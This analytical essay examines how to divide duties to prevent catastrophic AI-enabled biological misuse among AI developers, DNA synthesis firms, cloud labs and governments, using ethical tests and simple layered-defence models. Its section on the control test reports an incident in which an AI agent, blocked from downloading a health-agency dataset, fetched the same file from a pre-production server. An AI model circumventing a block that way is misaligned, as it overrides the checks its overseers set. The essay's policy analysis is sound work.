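# Dividing the duty to prevent catastrophic AI misuse among AI developers, suppliers and governments

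## The parties involved and what each can stop

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause mass casualties or comparable harm. AI has increased a long-standing concern about it, because a model that can explain laboratory methods or propose new biological sequences might let more people attempt what once took a state's resources. But a person who wanted to turn AI advice into a biological weapon would still need genetic material, equipment and somewhere to work, and the firms and institutions they dealt with to get these may be able to refuse. The dispute is over how to divide the duty to act before harm occurs, as distinct from blame or compensation afterwards.

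Most of the examples come from biology, where private firms now guard part of the route to a weapon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives some history in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The American government's biological weapons programme employed around 4,500 people during the Second World War. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members. In 2017 two Canadian scientists recreated the extinct horsepox virus for vaccine and cancer research, at a cost of about $100,000, using DNA that a commercial firm sent them by post.

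CSIS argues from these cases that the barriers have steadily fallen. The cases show a rough trend at best, because Aum's biological attacks failed and the two people who synthesized horsepox were trained scientists doing legitimate work. But part of the process now involves ordering from a company.

### The misuse pathway

The misuse pathway is the sequence of steps from intention to harm, each of which may offer a chance to stop the attempt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives one version, in which an idea for a threat is followed by a loop of designing, building, testing and learning. Six simpler headings are enough for dividing up duties: information, design, obtaining material, laboratory work, release and response. The attacker takes only the first five steps, but response is included because its speed affects how many people an attack harms. Downstream controls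 are the checks that apply after a person has used an AI model, such as those on DNA orders, equipment and laboratory services.

**Information.** AI developers, the companies or groups that train and release models, add to the danger through uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats a textbook provides almost no uplift. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), uplift so far looks larger for computer work than for laboratory work.

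A developer that runs a model on its own systems can read users' requests and block them. Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) describes one case from a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and escape immunity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked users who were scientists. This is Anthropic's account of its own service, and a proposal for risky research is far from proof of a plot.

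If a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can no longer see or control how people use it. Chan and colleagues regard access as the most consequential safeguard for this reason. The developer can monitor use, withdraw access and check outputs only if it runs the deployment.

**Design.** Specialised biological AI tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and predict or propose new ones. Their makers can be quite unlike chatbot companies. A nonprofit institute, a university and a chip designer built Evo 2, one of the largest of these tools, according to CSIS. Most of the tools do not hold conversations. Chan and colleagues explain that they cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, so protection has to come from choices about training data, access and output checks.

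Only 3% of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025, according to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. Stewart also cites an investigation by the research organisations RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which rated 13 tools as high-risk and in need of immediate action. Eight of the 13 are open-source, so their makers can do little to refuse anyone access.

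**Obtaining material.** Synthesis screening means checking what DNA or RNA a customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before making or shipping it. Private organisations took the first steps after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and in the mid-2000s they wrote screening software for firms to use voluntarily, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Most suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to both checks. Stewart notes that membership is still voluntary and that screening raises many false alarms, which people must review at some expense.

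A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, which screening should flag. The term covers more than the official lists. CSIS counts 63 entries on the US list of regulated agents and toxins, and roughly 150 including export-controlled items. The US health department wanted suppliers to look beyond these lists because other sequences may also contribute to harm in a new genetic setting, as it explained in the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). The department addressed customers as well as suppliers. *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a page from its preparedness office, ASPR, mentions best practices for institutions, individual users and resellers, who also handle the material and pass it on.

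A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so the user does not have to order it from an outside firm. The manufacturer therefore has to do the screening that a DNA supplier would otherwise do, either when it sells the machine or through software that checks each job. The US government's 2026 screening policy, issued on 5 November, covers these machines for federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University doubts that this closes the gap. She points out in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that the policy covers only newly sold machines and that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Even perfect screening by suppliers would therefore cover only one of several routes.

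**Laboratory work.** A cloud lab is an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers. It is different from a cloud computing provider, which rents out the machines that AI models run on. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology firm, connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures, cutting the cost of a benchmark protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

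The operator of such a laboratory can inspect the experiment itself, which neither the AI developer nor the DNA supplier can do. An ordinary laboratory can also inspect its own staff's experiments, but Chan and colleagues highlight that insiders already have authorisation, so the usual checks on outsiders do little to stop them.

**Release and response.** Police and intelligence services can act at any step before release if someone tells them where to look. Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative explain in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the 2026 policy requires screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity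 in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* treats this gap as more serious now that laboratory-made samples can pass for routine ones.

After a pathogen is released, public-health agencies and hospitals have to respond. They would need much the same vaccines and surveillance for a natural epidemic, and Gronvall wants more funding for this preparation whatever the source of the next pandemic.

Chan and colleagues set out a matrix of eight actors, with an obligation, a control point and a current gap for each. The table arranges those eight along the pathway and adds police, intelligence and border agencies. The last two columns depend on the kind of contact each party has with a would-be attacker.

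| Step | Party | What it can see | What it can refuse or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | Research funders | Proposals, applicants and their institutions | Refuse the money |
| Information | Developers of general AI models | Conversations and account activity, while they host the model | Refuse an answer, close an account, hold back a release |
| Information and design | Cloud computing providers | Who rents computing power, and some patterns of use | Refuse or end the service |
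| Design | Makers of specialised biological AI tools | Requests and generated sequences, if they host the tool | Refuse access, leave sensitive data out of training |
| Obtaining material | DNA synthesis firms | The sequence in each order and the customer's identity | Refuse the order, report it |
| Obtaining material | Makers of benchtop synthesizers | The buyer, and each job if the machine checks it | Refuse the sale, block the job |
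| Laboratory work | Cloud labs and other laboratory operators | Instructions, materials and results on their own premises | Refuse the run, require a person's approval |
| Any step up to release | Police and intelligence services | Tips, flagged orders, the results of their own inquiries | Question, search, arrest |
| Transport | Border agencies | Shipments and travellers' goods | Refuse entry or exit, seize material |
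| Response | Public-health agencies | Patient reports, laboratory results, wastewater samples | Warn, treat, vaccinate |
| All steps | Regulators | Whatever firms must report and inspectors find | Set minimum standards, penalise breaches |

### Why no party sees the whole pathway

Almost nothing in the third column repeats. The developer has conversations, the supplier has orders, and the agency has reports that somebody else chose to send. Nothing ordinarily connects an account with a chatbot company to a customer record at a DNA firm. Suppliers may also be unable to share order records with each other, in which case none can judge what a customer's combined purchases amount to. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers keep shared logs to address this. Customers have commercial reasons to keep their sequences private, but the review also describes SecureDNA, a system that can check an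 order against a hazard database without revealing either.

In the chikungunya request, the developer had a draft proposal. A funder would have had the finished proposal and the applicant's name, employer and record, and could have asked whether the work had a public-health purpose and proper containment. A DNA supplier would have had a sequence and a delivery address, perhaps a university's. Any of them might reasonably have taken the applicant for an ordinary virologist, and might have been right, since research on how viruses escape immunity also serves vaccine design.

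The parties at the start of the pathway can stop an attempt simply by refusing a request, but they have the weakest evidence of intent, and if they act on all of it they will turn away honest researchers. A public-health agency gets strong evidence that something is wrong only after people are ill.

### Who acts, who pays, who answers

Arguments about responsibility in this field often confuse who should act with who should pay. Who should act depends on what a party can see and refuse, and the matrix in Chan and colleagues deals mainly with this question. The party that should act is not necessarily the one that should pay. A firm that screens its orders spends money on software and reviewers, while the benefit goes to the public, including the customers of competitors that skip the checks. Screening software also needs constant updating, and the Hindustan Times article notes that someone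 has to fund it. One can consistently hold that suppliers must screen and that taxpayers should cover the bill.

Under the 2026 screening policy, the party that does the work, the party that pays for it and the party that answers for a failure can differ. Suppliers do the screening and initially pay for it, but the heaviest sanctions that NTI describes apply to recipients of federal research money. A violation can end a recipient's funding immediately and bar it from more for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole institution.

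A party can be accountable for following a procedure without being accountable for an attack. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, said a separate July 2026 policy on high-risk research would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A funder could fully meet that standard and still have funded work that later did harm.

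Holding someone responsible for the harm itself requires tracing its source, which can take years. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators only later found that the victims' locations formed a line downwind of a military plant, and traced the outbreak to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

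## Tests for deciding who owes a duty

Duties to prevent catastrophic AI misuse have to be assigned before anyone knows which chatbot or DNA supplier an attacker will use, so assigning them takes a rule based on facts about the parties. Writers in ethics, law and economics have mostly relied on five tests: causal contribution to the danger, control over a step in the misuse pathway, the cost of prevention, benefit from the risky activity, and ability to pay.

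### Causal contribution to the danger

Under one test, a party owes a duty if its conduct makes the danger greater than it would otherwise be. Applying the test means comparing the world with and without that conduct. For an AI developer, the difference is the uplift its model gives to people who would misuse it, so a developer whose model provides little uplift owes little duty.

A test based on who created the danger is appealing because those people have a stronger duty to deal with it than bystanders do. *Seumas Miller* (Szigeti, 2015), a reply to the philosopher of that name, adds the practical reason that judgements of responsibility should guide action. Szigeti concludes that someone deciding what to do should pay particular attention to acts that could be necessary or sufficient for a harm.

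This test works poorly when there is more than one route to the same harm. Suppose two DNA firms ship without checking orders. If either refuses a dangerous order, the customer buys from the other. Neither sale is necessary for the harm, so each firm can truthfully say that refusing would change nothing, and under this test neither owes the duty. Szigeti concedes that cases of overdetermination, in which more than one cause would have been enough, are tricky.

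The political philosopher Iris Marion Young avoided this problem by dropping the requirement for a traceable link. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2006) argues that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust social process shares responsibility for changing it. Her example is the clothing trade. In a shorter version with the same title (Young, 2005), the American retailer J.C. Penney buys through an importer, which passes its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter uses a contractor, who organises small factories and people working at home. Nobody can trace a particular worker's long hours to a particular shopper's purchase.

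Young calls this the social connection model and contrasts it with a liability model, in which responsibility falls on a wrongdoer who broke normal standards. Under her model, finding one culprit does not clear everyone else, and the normal standards may themselves be the problem. Responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and the participants share it and can fulfill it only by acting together.

Much of this carries over to the two DNA firms. Both take part in a market where selling without checks is normal, so both have reason to help change it, and neither can excuse itself by blaming the other. But the fit is imperfect, because sweatshop conditions result from ordinary business, while a biological attack would be a crime, and Young keeps the liability model for people who commit crimes. She also admits that she has not worked out how much each participant owes. Her main guide is power,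 so those with more influence over the process have more responsibility.

### Control over the step

Under this test, a party owes a duty if it has enough information to recognise a dangerous step and the power to stop it. The argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and that a duty achieves most when it falls on someone who can carry it out.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminology paper, assigns prevention duties by position and control and keeps them separate from blame. It borrows three roles from crime prevention: a handler restrains the possible offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting. The paper covers 18 incidents in which AI systems acted on their own and excludes misuse directed by a human. Its findings about who failed therefore do not apply to cases where a person plans an attack, though its method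 might.

In one incident, a security service blocked an AI agent from downloading a dataset from an Australian health agency, and the agent fetched the same public file from the agency's pre-production server. Lemieux and Abouzeid list that server among the cheapest places to have intervened, but they add that a victim's ability to prevent something does not by itself show that the victim had a duty to prevent it. Control is a reason to consider a party for a duty, but other factors, such as its resources and role, must also count.

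The control test gives the wrong result when a party can give up its control. A developer that releases an open-weight model can no longer refuse requests, so if the test is applied only at the moment of misuse, the release reduces the developer's duty. A DNA firm could reduce its duty in the same way by choosing never to look at its customers' sequences. The sensible fix is to ask what a party could have controlled before it made that choice, so that the developer's duty applies when it decides whether to release the model.

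### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic test assigns the duty to the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, provided that prevention costs less than the harm it is expected to avert. The test comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) treats accident law as a way to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, within the limits of justice.

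Suppose an attack that would cause $100 billion in losses has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so a precaution that halves the chance is worth up to $5 million a year. If several parties could each achieve that reduction, the one that can do it at the lowest cost should. That cost must include losses to other people, such as the work that honest scientists abandon because a filter keeps blocking their requests.

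The best argument for the test is that putting the duty on anyone else wastes money that could have bought more safety. But the test can put the duty on the intended victims. If the cheapest protection against an airborne attack were for every household to keep masks in a cupboard, those households would owe the duty, even though they did nothing to create the danger. Calabresi's limits of justice are meant to prevent results like this, but they can't be derived from the cost calculation.

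The test is also harder to apply to attacks than to accidents, because an attacker may well look for the least careful supplier, whereas a careless driver does not look for the least protected crossing. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that people working in crime prevention expect displacement, in which offenders who are blocked from one route turn to another. A cheap precaution at one firm may therefore be less cost-effective than it appears.

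### Benefit from the risky activity

One test gives a party a larger share of the duty the more it gains from the activity that creates the risk. The argument for this test is that it is unfair for a company to keep the profit from a risky product while leaving the public to bear a risk it never agreed to.

However, a party's benefit can be out of proportion to the danger it creates. Under a benefit test, a university that gives away a powerful biological design tool may earn nothing from it and so would owe nothing, while a vaccine company with excellent controls and large profits would owe a great deal. It is also hard to decide who counts as a beneficiary. Patients gain from cheap DNA and better drugs, and so does anyone who may one day be a patient. Applied strictly, the test would spread the duty across nearly everyone, much like general taxation.

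### Ability to pay

Under the last test, parties with more resources owe more. A cost that would close a small firm might be minor for a large one, so the same amount of safety causes less hardship if the richer party pays for it. A party will also probably fail to meet a duty it cannot afford.

Used alone, a test of ability to pay could assign duties to anyone with enough money. A supermarket chain could easily afford to screen DNA orders, though it has nothing to do with them. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) avoids this by basing the duties of the world's affluent on both their capacity to help and a special relationship to the problem. Even with that second condition, the test can penalise prudence. If one DNA firm saves for compliance and a rival of the same size pays out all its profits, the saver has more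 money and so owes more.

### A customer, a chatbot and a small DNA firm

In this hypothetical case, a customer spends several weeks using a chatbot to plan a laboratory project, asking about schedules, budgets and equipment. Most of the questions are ones any microbiology student might ask, and the developer's systems do not intervene. The customer then orders DNA that includes a sequence of concern from a firm with twelve staff, which ships it without checking the sequence or the buyer. The customer has no federal funding, so the 2026 screening policy does not apply to the order.

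Screening would cost the firm $80,000 a year, which is more than its annual profit of $50,000. The developer earns billions. To reduce the danger by the same amount, it would have to make its filters so much stricter that the cost, mostly from refusing honest biologists, would be $5 million a year.

| Test | Who owes the duty | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | The firm, and the developer to the extent of its uplift | Another supplier that would have filled the order |
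| Control over the step | The firm, which has the sequence and the address | Clear signs of intent in the conversations |
| Cheapest cost avoider | The firm, at $80,000 against $5 million | A shared screening service that someone could run for less |
| Benefit | The developer, if its whole business counts | Counting only what each earned from this customer |
| Ability to pay | The developer | Bringing in the government as a possible payer |

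The causal answer is less certain than it looks in the table. The firm's sale made no difference if the customer could have bought from another careless supplier, and the chatbot made no difference if it only repeated what the customer could have found in a library. Strictly applied, the test could therefore leave only the customer responsible, which is correct about blame but doesn't help with prevention. Young's model would also give responsibility to the firm, the developer, the other careless suppliers and the legislators who left the gap open.

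How much each company benefits depends heavily on which income is counted. The developer may have earned $20 from a month's subscription, while the firm earned several hundred dollars from the order. Across their whole businesses, the developer earns far more, but most of that income comes from people writing emails and computer code, and it is not obvious that this income should create a duty about DNA.

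The serious conflict is between the tests of control and ability to pay. The firm is in the best position to stop the order but cannot afford to. If it bears the whole duty, it may close or quietly go on as before. If the developer bears the whole duty because it is rich, it spends $5 million to achieve what $80,000 would have, and honest biologists bear much of the burden.

### Weighing several grounds at once

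In *Distributing responsibilities*, the political philosopher David Miller (2001) addresses a similar conflict in arguments about poverty and disaster. He asks who has a special obligation, not shared equally by everybody, to put a bad situation right, and calls this remedial responsibility. He considers causal responsibility, moral responsibility, capacity and community, and finds that none is enough alone. He proposes a connection theory, in which any of these ties can link a party to the people who need help. When several parties have ties, the theory requires comparing the strength of those ties.

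Miller's 2007 version of the list adds benefit and outcome responsibility. Dzah, in a thesis at Central European University, counts six factors in it and reads Miller as giving them equal weight. Part of Miller's motive is that leaving nobody responsible is worse than choosing the responsible party imperfectly. In a passage Brooks quotes, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could remedy it.

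Miller's theory works better than any single test in the invented case because it gives duties to both the firm, through its causal and practical ties, and the developer, through its capacity and benefit. But Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and distributing responsibilities*, objects that states to blame for causing deprivation may escape the duty to remedy it. A careless DNA supplier might likewise escape its duty if a much richer company were also involved. Miller was also writing about suffering that already exists. A missing check at a DNA firm has not hurt anyone yet, and the size of the danger is disputed, so the parties may disagree about whether there is anything to remedy.

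### What 272 experts thought

Asking people who study the subject might settle the weights. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 AI experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one within their expertise, the experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

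Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all risks. Agreement on these ratings was particularly strong for malicious use, the group of risks that includes weapons. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received 4 or 5 for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and firms that supply computing power and data received comparatively low ratings.

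The weapons category covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with the two other highest-rated risks. The experts gave it a 21% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new protections (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), and a 12% chance with "pragmatic mitigations". These estimates are not specific to biological weapons, because the category also includes autonomous weapons and malicious software, and a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues present the figures as expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

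The list of parties is a larger problem for dividing duties. It includes two kinds of AI developer, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users and affected people. It omits DNA suppliers, equipment makers and laboratories for hire, so no expert could rate the firm in the invented case. A panel of AI specialists choosing among AI companies, their users and governments will naturally put AI companies near the top. The result shows how the panel would divide responsibility within the AI industry, but it provides very little evidence about the industry's share compared with a DNA supplier's.

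The ratings also merge several of the tests. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and they acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. The written comments show experts using the same scale to answer different questions. On weapons and cyberattacks, one expert based responsibility on control, placing it primarily on companies that deploy AI systems and on specialised developers whose products enable biological or chemical work, with general-purpose developers a step below. On fraud, another gave governance bodies a low rating, comparing regulators to judges, who hold offenders to account but are not responsible for the crimes. Many people who rated governance bodies highly may have agreed with that expert about what regulators should do.

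More data would not remove this kind of disagreement. Saeri and colleagues describe the dispute over responsibility as "largely normative", meaning that it depends on how much weight distant causes should have compared with immediate ones. The experts' agreement is some evidence, since they know where AI developers can intervene. But it cannot show that capability should matter more than cost or ability to pay, because the survey did not ask about either.

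### From who acts to who pays

Splitting the duty into a duty to act and a duty to pay removes the apparent conflict between control and ability to pay in the invented case. The firm screens, because it has the sequence and can do the work for $80,000, but who should pay the $80,000 remains open. Control is a test for who should act, while benefit and ability to pay are mostly tests for who should pay. Causal contribution can be a test for either, as when a factory has to clean up a river itself or pay someone else to do it.

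Calabresi's test is hard to apply when one party prevents harm and another pays, because he deliberately joined the two roles. He wanted the cheapest cost avoider to bear the cost of accidents so that it would have a reason to prevent them. If somebody else pays for a firm's screening, that reason weakens, and the firm may buy the software, collect the money and ignore the alerts. Whoever pays will need some way to check the work, and the firm will need something to lose if it does the work badly. Making firms pay for the harm itself is also difficult, since a company with twelve staff could never cover the cost of an epidemic.

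At least three parties could pay, and there is a case for each. The developer could pay because it has resources and some connection to the risk, and $80,000 is far less than the $5 million its own stricter filters would cost. Taxpayers could pay because the whole public would be safer. The DNA firm could also pay and pass the cost on to its customers, but that seems hopeless while its rivals sell unscreened DNA for less.

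The clothing manufacturers Young describes make the same complaint, that they are barely solvent and competitors will undercut them if they treat workers better. She gives the usual justification for state-enforced labour standards, that they let employers who want to behave decently do so without fear of losing business to those who do not. If every DNA supplier had to screen, the small firm could raise its prices with less fear of losing customers. How much it can afford therefore depends partly on the rules its competitors face.

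Subsidizing only suppliers that newly start screening also creates a fairness problem, because careless suppliers would get money while those that have screened for years at their own expense would get nothing. Paying every supplier that screens would avoid this, but it would cost much more, and most of the money would go to firms that were already screening.

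## How the value of one party's control depends on the others

Screening would cost the small DNA firm $80,000 a year, and how much safety that adds depends on what AI developers and rival firms do. If AI developers already stop most would-be attackers, the firm has few left to catch. If a rival ships without checking, the customers the firm turns away can order there instead. A small model illustrates both effects, but its numbers are invented and don't indicate the size of the real danger.

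### Two controls in a row

Suppose every attacker needs advice from an AI model and then has to order DNA. Let d1 be the share of attempts that AI developers' safeguards stop, and d2 the share that DNA screening stops. Stopping an attempt means that the person gives up, so a refusal that merely sends someone to another chatbot does not count. Suppose also that the controls are independent, so people who have got past the AI safeguards are no better than anyone else at getting past screening. Then the share of attempts that gets through both is

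(1 - d1)(1 - d2)

If developers and suppliers each stop half of the attempts that reach them, 25% get through. If suppliers improve their screening to stop 90%, only 5% do. If screening still stopped only half, developers would have to raise their own share from 50% to 90% to reach the same 5%. Attempts that pass both controls may still fail in the laboratory.

Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth, and often picture the protections as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. The approach is appealing because several mediocre protections can match one excellent one, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains. If two independent protections each fail one time in ten, both will fail together only one time in a hundred.

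A complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". In this model, a layer's worth depends on how much the other layer stops. Raising d1 by ten percentage points stops another five attempts in every hundred if screening stops half of them, but only one in every hundred if screening stops 90%. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) derives the same diminishing returns for computer networks, where each new layer can stop only what the earlier ones missed.

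Developers' filters and suppliers' screening are partial substitutes. Better screening would let developers loosen their filters and refuse fewer honest biologists. Poor screening gives developers a reason to adopt a compensating safeguard, meaning a control that one party makes stricter because another party's is weak or missing.

Controls that look strong against one attacker may be inadequate against many. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one attempt gets past every layer. With ten independent attempts, that chance is 94% if each has a 25% chance of getting through, and 40% if each has a 5% chance.

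### Attackers who never meet the AI safeguards

Some attackers may not need a guarded model at all. They may use an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, or rely on training they already have. Let a be the share of attackers who depend on a guarded model. AI companies' safeguards can stop only these people, but everyone still faces screening, so the share that gets through becomes

(1 - d2)[a(1 - d1) + (1 - a)]

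The bracket adds the dependent attackers whom the AI safeguards miss to the attackers who never face those safeguards.

| Attackers who depend on a guarded model (a) | AI safeguards stop (d1) | Screening stops (d2) | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 50% | 90% | 7% |

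If a is 0.6 and suppliers' screening stops half, even perfect AI safeguards leave 20%. Suppliers could get the same result by raising the share they stop from 50% to about 71%, while AI safeguards stop only half.

Developers can compensate for weak screening only up to a point. However much they spend, the share of attackers who get through cannot fall below (1 - d2)(1 - a), which is the share who avoid guarded models and then get past screening. If a is 0.6, screening has to stop at least 87.5% of the attackers who reach it to bring the total down to 5%.

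If a is close to 1, the limit almost disappears. With a at 0.95 and screening at half, perfect AI safeguards would leave 2.5%, and asking developers to make up for careless suppliers would be much more reasonable. People who disagree about whether developers should do this may just be assuming different values of a.

No single developer controls a. FAR.AI, which tests the safeguards of AI models, warns in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that safeguards vary greatly between companies, so people whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. The share of attackers who depend on any one company's model may be much smaller than the share who depend on some guarded model. Eight of the 13 biological tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience rated as high-risk are open-source, though the share of attackers who use open-source tools may differ.

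Safeguards on open-weight models might still deter some misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a theoretical study of open releases, distinguishes sophisticated users, who can remove the default safeguards, from opportunistic ones, some of whom will not bother. If default safeguards deter a quarter of the 40% who avoid guarded models in the example, the 20% limit falls to 15%. Safeguards also hinder people doing defensive work, and in the study this harm can outweigh the benefit, depending on the numbers.

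In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. With stronger AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

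But the AI safeguards in that scenario required the most advanced models to stay proprietary, which amounts to setting *a* near 1. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to a world where capable open-weight models are available. It is also opinion, and the institute reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with novices.

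### Dividing the work at least cost

Suppose a government has decided what share of attempts it can tolerate, and wants to reach that target as cheaply as possible. Let C1(d1) be what it costs for AI safeguards to stop a share d1, and C2(d2) the cost of screening that stops a share d2. Both should include losses to honest researchers. If every attacker depends on a guarded model and the controls are independent, the cheapest division satisfies

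C1'(d1)(1 - d1) = C2'(d2)(1 - d2)

C1'(d1) is the marginal cost of AI safeguards, the rate at which their cost rises with d1. Multiplying it by (1 - d1), the share they miss, gives the marginal cost of a proportional cut in that share. The right-hand side is the same quantity for screening. The total is the product of the two missed shares, so cutting either by 1% cuts the total by 1%. If a 1% cut costs less at the DNA firms, they should do more and the developers less until the two costs are equal.

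Suppose AI safeguards that stop a share d1 of misuse attempts cost $4 million times d1/(1 - d1), and screening across all suppliers that stops a share d2 of the rest costs $1 million times d2/(1 - d2). Both costs rise steeply as the share stopped approaches 100%. The cheapest way to let only 4% of attempts through is for developers to stop 60%, for $6 million, and suppliers to stop 90% of the rest, for $9 million, which totals $15 million. If suppliers stop only half of what reaches them, developers have to stop 92%, and the total rises to $47 million.

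In this example, suppliers spend more money than developers because their control is cheaper and it therefore makes sense for them to do more of the work. That is a reason to decide who pays separately from who acts. Developers still do some of the work. Similarly, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* notes that putting all the liability on Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider, which Varian calls the "least-cost avoider", is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as when reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

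If only a share a of attackers use guarded models, the developers' side of the condition becomes C1'(d1)(1 - a × d1)/a. When a is 0.6 and AI safeguards stop half of the people they apply to, the same proportional cut in the total costs developers about 2.3 times as much as when a is 1. The cheapest plan then moves work from developers to suppliers.

### Controls that fail together

AI safeguards and supplier screening probably don't fail independently. A trained virologist may be better than a novice both at getting useful answers from a model and at looking like a legitimate customer. If the safeguards stop half of all attempts, mostly the clumsy ones, then screening that would have stopped half of the original group may stop only 20% of the rest. In that case, 40% of all attempts get through both, compared with 25% under independence.

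*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, explains that having two barriers does not make them independent, and that a shared cause of failure can remove much of the protection. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a software experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to do the same job. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicted, because people with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard places. DNA suppliers that all check orders against the same database could easily share its gaps.

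If two controls each stop half of all attempts, the share that gets past both can be anything from zero to 50%. It is zero if each control catches exactly the attempts the other misses, and 50% if both catch the same attempts, because the second control then adds nothing. A warning from a developer to a supplier could bring that share closer to zero, because the supplier would know where to look.

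Attackers also adapt to defences, which the Swiss cheese model doesn't capture. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends layered defences, including controls on laboratory equipment and reagents, but cautions that this approach is unlikely to be enough alone because it focuses on preventing accidents.

### The least careful supplier

So far the model has treated screening as one control, but suppliers differ. Suppose ten firms sell equal amounts of DNA. Nine stop 90% of dangerous orders and one checks nothing. If attackers choose a firm at random, the industry stops 81% of dangerous orders. If they can all find the careless firm, it stops none. If AI safeguards also stop half of attempts, the share of attempts that gets through rises from 9.5% to 50% when attackers can find the careless firm, although no firm has changed its behaviour.

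Hirshleifer (1983) named this pattern in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a paper on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to pay for them. In the weakest-link case, everyone gets the smallest amount that any individual provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts. Varian illustrates the first case with a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and the second with a city that has several walls, where only the highest matters.

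Suppliers are close to the weakest-link case if attackers can choose between them, and so are AI developers if attackers can move freely between models. AI safeguards and screening are closer to the best-shot case when they catch the same people, since only the stricter one matters. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses less extreme "weaker-link" and "better-shot" versions, which are probably more realistic because some attackers will not know which firm is careless.

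Parties are more tempted to free-ride, or rely on others' efforts instead of contributing, in the best-shot case than in the weakest-link case. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions also fall further short of what is best for the group in the best-shot case. A party that expects another to make the biggest effort has no reason to make a smaller one. In the weakest-link case, nobody else's effort can make up for a party that does too little. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for the predictions about both cases in experiments where people contributed in turn.

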